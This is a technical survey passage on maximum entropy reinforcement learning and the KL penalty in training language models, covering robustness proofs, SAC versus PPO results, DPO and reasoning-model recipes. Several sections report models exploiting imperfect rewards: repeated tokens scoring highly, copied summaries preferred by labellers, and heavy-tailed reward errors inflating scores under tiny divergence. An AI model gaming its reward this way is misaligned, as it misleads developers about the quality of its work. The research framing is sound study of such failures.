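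In a larger set of control tasks, Yu and colleagues found that SACLite generally performed at least as well as soft actor-critic and was at least as robust. Earlier evidence was limited. Schulman and colleagues had compared the two uses of entropy on six Atari games and found that including it in the value estimates was "the same or possibly better". A 2020 comparison found no significant benefit on one Atari game and a benefit on a pole-balancing task only with certain settings. These results suggest that most of the practical benefit of entropy comes from keeping the current action random. Planning for later randomness, which distinguishes maximum entropy learning from Boltzmann exploration, seems to add little on ordinary control tasks.

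### What the robustness theorem guarantees

The Minitaur trial did not isolate the effect of entropy on robustness. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that entropy can make a policy robust, within limits. They imagine an adversary who sees the agent's policy and then replaces the reward function r with another one, r̃. With only one step to plan and a temperature of 1, the adversary may choose any r̃ that satisfies

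log Σ exp(r(a) − r̃(a)) ≤ ε

where the sum is over actions. One of their examples has two arms that pay 2 and 1. If ε is log 2, the original rewards just satisfy the condition, since both differences are zero and the sum is 2. The adversary can then lower one arm's reward only by raising the other's. Its most harmful choice is to subtract log(2π(a)) from each reward, which lowers the reward of any arm that the agent chooses more than half the time. The agent's average reward is then

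Σ π(a) r(a) + H(π) − log 2

This is the maximum entropy objective minus a constant, so the Boltzmann policy has the best guarantee of any policy.

| Policy | Average with original rewards | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|
| Always the better arm | 2 | 1.31 |
| Boltzmann policy (better arm 73% of the time) | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| Each arm half the time | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The adversary's best response to the Boltzmann policy is to set both arms' rewards to 1.62. An agent that always takes the better arm loses log 2 in the worst case, when the adversary lowers that arm's reward and greatly raises the reward of the arm the agent never takes. The better guarantee therefore requires the agent to keep acting randomly after training. Soft actor-critic often uses its mean action in tests, which corresponds to always choosing the better arm in this example.

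Eysenbach and Levine point out that a higher temperature can shrink the set of rewards covered. This happens when ε is zero, which means the adversary can only raise rewards. If ε is just large enough for the original rewards to satisfy the condition, a higher temperature enlarges the set.

For a robot, changes in the physical environment usually matter more than changes in reward. The theorem covers them only if the agent trains on a different, pessimistic reward. To be robust for a positive reward r over T steps, it must train on

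(1/T) log r(s,a) + H(s′|s,a)

The logarithm penalises low rewards heavily. The second term, the entropy of the next state, favours places where the outcome is already uncertain. It is hard to calculate without a model of the environment, but it can be ignored if the randomness is the same everywhere. The theorem gives no such guarantee for the reward the agent trains on.

The range of changes covered also depends on how random the policy is. With discrete states and actions, the bound on the adversary is at least T times the policy's average entropy, so a strong guarantee generally needs a large temperature. The set of changes covered can also be unusual. In an example with Gaussian noise, the adversary could shift the next state only if it also increased the noise, because a shift alone incurred an infinite penalty.

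### Tests with moved objects

In Eysenbach and Levine's experiments, maximum entropy policies were more robust than the theorem guarantees. They trained a simulated robot to insert a peg into a hole, then searched for the shift in the hole's position that was worst for each policy. With small shifts, ordinary and maximum entropy policies both succeeded nearly every time. With shifts of 1.5 or 2 cm, only the maximum entropy policy succeeded, and with larger shifts neither did. The maximum entropy policy had learned many routes to the hole, while the ordinary policy always took the same one. The training reward was a bonus of 100 for inserting the peg plus some guidance along the way, rather than the theorem's pessimistic reward.

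A pushing task gives clearer evidence that entropy was responsible, because Eysenbach and Levine ran the same code with temperatures of 0.01 and 0.00001. When they placed an obstacle on the usual route, the policy with the higher temperature often pushed the puck around it, while the lower-temperature policy, which was nearly deterministic, almost always hit the obstacle. In another test, they moved the puck after 20 steps of an episode. All the policies performed well when the puck was left alone, but only the one with the highest temperature withstood large displacements.

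In a navigation task with penalty zones near the start, the maximum entropy policy moved precisely past the zones and more randomly afterwards, so it often got round a new obstacle. An ordinary policy with added Gaussian noise could also get round the obstacle, but it strayed into the penalty zones.

When Eysenbach and Levine changed the masses of simulated robots, soft actor-critic with a large temperature did at least as well as two methods that train against an explicit adversary. Those methods were built on the older DDPG, but larger networks, a second critic or more exploration noise mostly did not improve them. The exception was a heavy hopper, for which larger networks made one of them the best method. A test with adversarial rewards is less informative because it measured almost exactly what soft actor-critic maximises. The worst-case reward was r(s,a) − log π(a|s), and its average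 is the reward plus the entropy.

### When entropy favours failure

Randomness hurts performance in tasks that demand precision. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example in which the entropy term leads the agent to the wrong choice even after training has converged. The agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number takes it to a good state, and any other number to a bad state. It then picks a second number. In the good state, numbers between −0.1 and 0.1 earn 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1. An agent that maximises reward alone goes to the good state and picks a number near zero.

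The soft values are

V(good) = α log(0.2 exp(1/α) + 1.8 exp(−20/α))

V(bad) = α log(2 exp(−1/α))

At α = 1, the good state is worth about −0.6 and the bad state about −0.3. The agent prefers the bad state because it can act completely at random there without making the outcome worse. At α = 0.1, the agent prefers the good state, which is worth about 0.84, compared with about −0.93 for the bad state.

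The change occurs at α = 2/log 10, or about 0.87, where 2 is the difference between the best rewards and 10 is used because only a tenth of the actions succeed. The threshold falls as a task requires more precision, and would be about 0.11 if success required the same accuracy from each of eight joints.

At α = 1, the exact Boltzmann policy still goes to the good state about 43% of the time. Soft actor-critic does worse because its policy is Gaussian. To avoid the penalty of 20, it needs a very narrow distribution in the good state, which lowers the soft value there to about −1.7, compared with −0.5 for the bad state. At the first step, the policy's single peak then settles among the actions that lead to the bad state. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, soft actor-critic failed on almost all its attempts, while PPO learned the correct choice.

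Zhang and colleagues prove that similar states can be added to any problem with continuous actions so that the ordinary optimal policy stays the same but the maximum entropy policy becomes as bad as the worst policy in the original problem. A low temperature limits the damage in the small example. At α = 0.1, the bad state's reward would have to exceed 0.77 to attract the agent, so the agent would lose less than 0.23 in reward by choosing it. The proof shows that such states can exist, but not how often they occur in real tasks.

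### Soft actor-critic against PPO

To see whether entropy causes failures in practice, Zhang and colleagues compared soft actor-critic with PPO, which had no entropy bonus, on six simulated tasks with five runs each. PPO did better at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor by setting the speed of each rotor, and controlling a four-legged robot with eight joints. Soft actor-critic could fly the quadrotor with simplified dynamics, but always failed with realistic ones.

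PPO differs from soft actor-critic in many ways besides entropy, so Zhang and colleagues trained extra critics without the entropy term on the same experience. In one state where the vehicle was about to leave its path, the critic without entropy gave the highest values to a small range of actions that braked and steered back, which PPO had also learned to do. The soft critic gave higher values to actions that took the vehicle further away. The stored experience was therefore enough to identify the right action, but the entropy term obscured it.

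They then built SAC-AdaEnt, which uses the ordinary critics to update the actor in states where the two kinds of critic give very different estimates. The actor's loss still includes entropy, so SAC-AdaEnt works much like SACLite in those states. They made the same change to soft Q-learning. The table gives average scores (higher is better) and standard deviations.

| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
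|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| Soft actor-critic, automatic α | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,083 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning with AdaEnt | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

The clearest improvement for soft actor-critic is on the quadrotor, where the average loss fell by about half. On the vehicle, the differences between its versions are no larger than the variation between runs. The fixed temperature of 0.2 may have suited some tasks badly, since the best value depends on the scale of the rewards. Setting the temperature automatically improved the average on the vehicle but worsened it on the quadrotor, and soft actor-critic still did not outperform PPO. An automatic temperature is the same in every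 state, so it cannot be low only where precision matters. SAC-AdaEnt can adjust for this, but Zhang and colleagues consider it impractical for robots with many joints because it has to compare the critics across the whole range of actions.

Soft actor-critic clearly beat PPO on the other three tasks. In one, an agent had to get round a wall to reach a goal, but moving straight towards the wall earned reward at first. PPO's policy became less random while the agent was heading for the wall, so it never found the way round. Soft actor-critic kept trying actions near the ends of the wall and got past it. PPO also lost its randomness too early on a two-link arm that had to swing up and balance. On the one-legged hopper, the soft critic rated a risky forward lean highly, while the ordinary critic rated it below more stable poses at that stage of training. The lean led to higher rewards later.

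## The KL penalty in training language models on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) treats a language model as a policy. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. People compare responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model r(x,y) that predicts which response y to a prompt x people will prefer. They then train the language model to maximise

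E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

The reference policy π_ref is usually the model as it was before this stage, and the KL coefficient β sets the cost of departing from it. This is the one-step problem again, with whole responses as actions, π_ref in place of μ and β in place of α. The optimum is therefore

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. With a uniform reference, the penalty acts as an entropy bonus and π* is the Boltzmann policy. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, points out that the formula also holds when an automatic check of correctness supplies the reward instead of human preferences.

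Suppose the reference policy gives answer A a probability of 0.9 and answer B 0.1, and B's reward is higher by 1. The optimal policy multiplies the reference odds of B by exp(1/β). B's probability becomes 0.23 at β = 1, 0.45 at β = 0.5 and more than 0.999 at β = 0.1. An entropy bonus at temperature 1, in place of the KL penalty, would give B a probability of 0.73 because it doesn't depend on the reference probabilities.

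An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its reward. Language models give every token some probability, but an answer that is 10²⁰ times less likely than another under the reference model needs about 46β more reward to become equally likely. Adding reference models does not remove this limit. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) shows that a weighted geometric mean of the references then replaces π_ref, so an answer still has zero probability if any one of them gives it zero.

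### From melodies to GPT-2

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, brought this kind of control from Todorov's work to neural networks that generate sequences. In place of passive dynamics, they used a network that had learned from 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. A fixed copy supplied the original probabilities p(a|s), while another copy learned to maximise the sum, over all notes, of

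r(s,a)/c + log p(a|s) − log π(a|s)

The constant c is the temperature. The reward came from rules of music theory, such as staying in key. The middle term favours notes that are likely under the original network, and the last term is the entropy bonus.

In the original network's melodies, 63% of notes belonged to excessively repeated passages. Training reduced this to almost zero, and listeners rated the new melodies significantly higher. Jaques and colleagues also tried a version without the entropy term. Listeners rated its melodies about as highly as those of the best version with the term, although it also sampled its notes at random after training.

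When Jaques and colleagues applied the same method to strings that represent molecules, they found an early example of a model exploiting an imperfect reward. Despite the penalty for diverging from the original network, the model learned to write a single "N" repeatedly or long chains of carbon atoms, which scored unrealistically well. The researchers had to add penalties for both.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, using a reward model fitted to human choices. They gave three reasons for the penalty: it "plays the role of an entropy bonus", it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, and it keeps the text coherent and on topic. People preferred continuations from the model trained on 5,000 comparisons to those from the original model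 88% of the time when the goal was positive sentiment, and 86% when it was vivid description.

Runs with the same β sometimes ended at very different divergences from the reference. Ziegler and colleagues therefore adjusted β during some runs, much as soft actor-critic adjusts its temperature. Each update raised β by up to 2% if the divergence was above a target and lowered it by up to 2% if it was below. The target was 10 nats (units of divergence using natural logarithms) for sentiment and 6 for description.

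### The reference as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the optimum π* as a Bayesian posterior. Bayesian inference updates a belief by multiplying a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and normalising the result. Here the reference is the prior and exp(r/β) is the evidence, so a smaller β means stronger evidence. As in the one-step problem, maximising the objective means minimising KL(π‖π*), so training moves the model towards the posterior.

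Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse does not depend on a faulty reward or poor exploration. Even if the reward model captured human preferences perfectly, a model asked for a poem would maximise its reward by always writing the same one. They cite work on translation, summarisation and dialogue in which training on reward alone made text less fluent and less varied.

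Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for training language models on human feedback, because other ways of approaching a target distribution also work well. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* objects that the Bayesian interpretation suits single responses better than tasks with several steps. A model that queries a search engine and acts on the results needs a good policy, since the outcome also depends on what the search returns. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian interpretation also offers little help in choosing β.

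The formula for the optimum can also be used in reverse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solve it for the reward and put the result into the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response is a logistic function σ of the difference in rewards:

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)))

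Z(x) cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model to make the observed human choices as probable as possible under the second line. It needs no separate reward model and generates no new responses during training. In the two-answer example at β = 1, B's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.23 and A's falls from 0.9 to 0.77. The difference between the two log ratios is 1, which equals B's reward advantage.

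### Closeness without variety

The KL penalty contains an entropy bonus, but it also contains a second term. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) writes the relation as

−KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

The sum rewards responses that are likely under the reference, and this reward can outweigh the entropy. The table shows this for the reference that gives A probability 0.9 and B probability 0.1.

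| Policy | KL from reference (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as reference | 0 | 0.33 |
| Always A | 0.11 | 0 |
| A and B equally often | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Always B | 2.30 | 0 |

A policy that always gives answer A has no variety, yet it is closer to the reference than the most varied policy.

Ziegler and colleagues tested whether entropy alone could replace the penalty. They trained a model to write positive text, with a classifier of product reviews as the reward. Without a penalty, the model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". With an entropy bonus instead, it produced different gibberish. The classifier rated both as 99.97% positive. An entropy bonus favours variety of any kind, so it doesn't favour the kinds of text that the reference model already produces, as the KL penalty does.

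The penalty keeps text fluent even when the reward is harmful. In one run, a coding error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. The model's text stayed close to natural language, but training favoured what people rated lowest. The labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote only that.

A penalty summed over tokens can also stay small when the model loses variety in only a few of them. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses reasoning models that earn reward when their answer matches the majority of their own attempts. Giving the same final answer every time incurs little divergence because it changes only a few tokens, while making the reasoning uniform would incur a divergence that grows with its length. The paper proposes excluding the final answer from both the reward updates and the KL term, so that the model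 can change its answers only by changing its reasoning.

### Over-optimising the reward model

The remaining purpose of the penalty is to keep the language model to responses that the reward model scores accurately. The penalty cannot help if the human judgements are misleading. When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles, it copied 98% of its sentences from the articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time, perhaps because copied sentences are easy to check for accuracy.

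Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when the reward model is a flawed copy of the true judge. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human judges and labelled 100,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues used these to build smaller proxy reward models, then trained language models against the proxies. The true score first rose and then fell, following the formula

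true score = d (a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. By this formula, the true score returns to its starting level when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better true scores.

These runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the true score at any given divergence stayed the same. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would. It also raised the proxy's score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and true scores. The researchers caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

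DPO has the same weakness, although it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula describes how often a judge prefers responses from models trained with DPO and similar methods.

The safety that a limit on divergence provides depends on what the reference model already does. If the reference produces a behaviour with probability q, making that behaviour certain requires a divergence of log(1/q). A reference that exploits a flaw in the reward once in 1,000 responses can therefore be changed to do so every time with a divergence of only 6.9 nats, which is within the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for sentiment. With a limit of 0.1 nats, the rate could rise to at most about 4%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) likewise concludes that a bound on divergence guarantees a low rate of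 such exploits only if the bound is small and the exploits are already rare in the reference.

Even a tiny divergence from the reference may allow a policy to earn an inflated score if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. Suppose a reference response has a 1/t² chance of scoring above t because of an error. A policy could behave like the reference almost always but raise this chance to 10/t, which adds more than 10 to the average score. The divergence is about 0.08 nats when t = 1,000 and about 0.00015 when t = 1,000,000. As t grows, the penalty vanishes but the average score stays inflated. True quality hardly changes, because nearly all the responses are the same as before.

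With a light tail, such as a chance of exp(−t), the same change requires about 10 nats for either value of t. Kwa and colleagues prove that lowering β can raise true quality indefinitely if quality has no upper limit and errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. With a heavy tail, Z(x) is infinite for every β, so the formula for the optimum no longer applies.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in open-source reward models. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal, and so light-tailed, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats, and this would have raised the average score by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring for the models they tested, but they doubt that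 errors are independent of quality in practice and warn that future rewards may have heavier tails. Capping the reward would prevent the particular failure that heavy tails cause.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which can penalise large increases in the probability of rare events more heavily. One special case leads to a chi-squared penalty, which depends on the squares of the probability ratios. In the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared divergence is about 100 for both values of t, so choosing rarer and more extreme errors no longer shrinks the penalty towards zero. The paper proves that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence prevents unlimited inflation of the reward. The proof assumes tails that fall faster than any power of t, so it does not cover the 1/t² example.

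Another approach is to train the reward model to avoid overestimating responses, as *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does. With an ordinary reward model, a policy trained with the KL penalty performed much better than one trained without it. With the pessimistic model, a policy trained without the penalty performed well despite moving far from the reference policy. The usefulness of the penalty therefore depends on the reward model's errors.

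### Reasoning models with a weak penalty or none

Many reasoning models learn from verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer to a mathematical or coding problem is correct, so there is no learned reward model to keep within its reliable range. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty as of 2026. But in slides that accompany the book, Lambert describes a move from adjustable coefficients to a small fixed β and, in many recipes for reasoning models, to no KL term. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* gives the example of open-instruct, a training library with a fixed β of 0.05.

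*GUI-Libra* (2026) attributes the KL penalty's omission from many recipes to efficiency, since the penalty requires running the reference model as well. However, it finds the penalty crucial for agents that operate graphical interfaces. The reward for these agents checks each action against the one shown in the training data, so it can count other valid actions as mistakes. Keeping the policy near the reference made scores on these data a more reliable guide to success in actual use.

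Dropping the penalty also removes the only term that favours variety among correct answers. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the optimal policy with the penalty multiplies the reference model's probability of every correct answer by the same factor. As *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, this policy approaches the reference model with wrong answers filtered out as the penalty's weight β approaches zero. Without the penalty, any mixture of correct answers is optimal, including one answer repeated every time.

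Without a KL penalty, a model's outputs can quickly lose variety. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, to write database queries. With β = 0, the model's entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps and its accuracy levelled off. A small penalty that decayed during training slowed the fall in entropy, and accuracy kept improving well past that point.

A stronger penalty can limit what the model learns. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tried to keep a trained model's reasoning usable by the original model. With a weak penalty (β = 0.001), the trained model solved problems as well as without one, but the original model was no better at taking over its work. With a stronger penalty (β = 0.1), the text stayed closer to what the original model would write, but accuracy fell by more than five percentage points and handovers became less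 successful.

The penalty may also be too weak to counteract a reward that directly favours certainty. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) studied models rewarded for signals such as their own confidence. A β of 0.005 slowed the loss of entropy but did not prevent eventual collapse.

Adding an ordinary entropy bonus is risky with a large vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, most of which make no sense at any given point in a text. *PAEC* (2026) warns that a uniform bonus can shift probability to such tokens. It instead applies a penalty only when the combined entropy at positions where the choice of token matters to the reasoning falls below a set minimum. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) makes the KL penalty depend on the original model's certainty, so the new model can explore more freely where the original's predictions were uncertain. On addition problems,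 this worked better than the standard KL penalty.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the KL penalty only counteracts a pressure towards collapse created by maximising average reward. Its alternative divides the reward for each outcome by the outcome's current probability, which makes rare successes more valuable. Without a penalty, this makes probabilities proportional to reward, so two equally good answers remain equally likely. Developers can then add a KL penalty solely to keep the model close to its reference.
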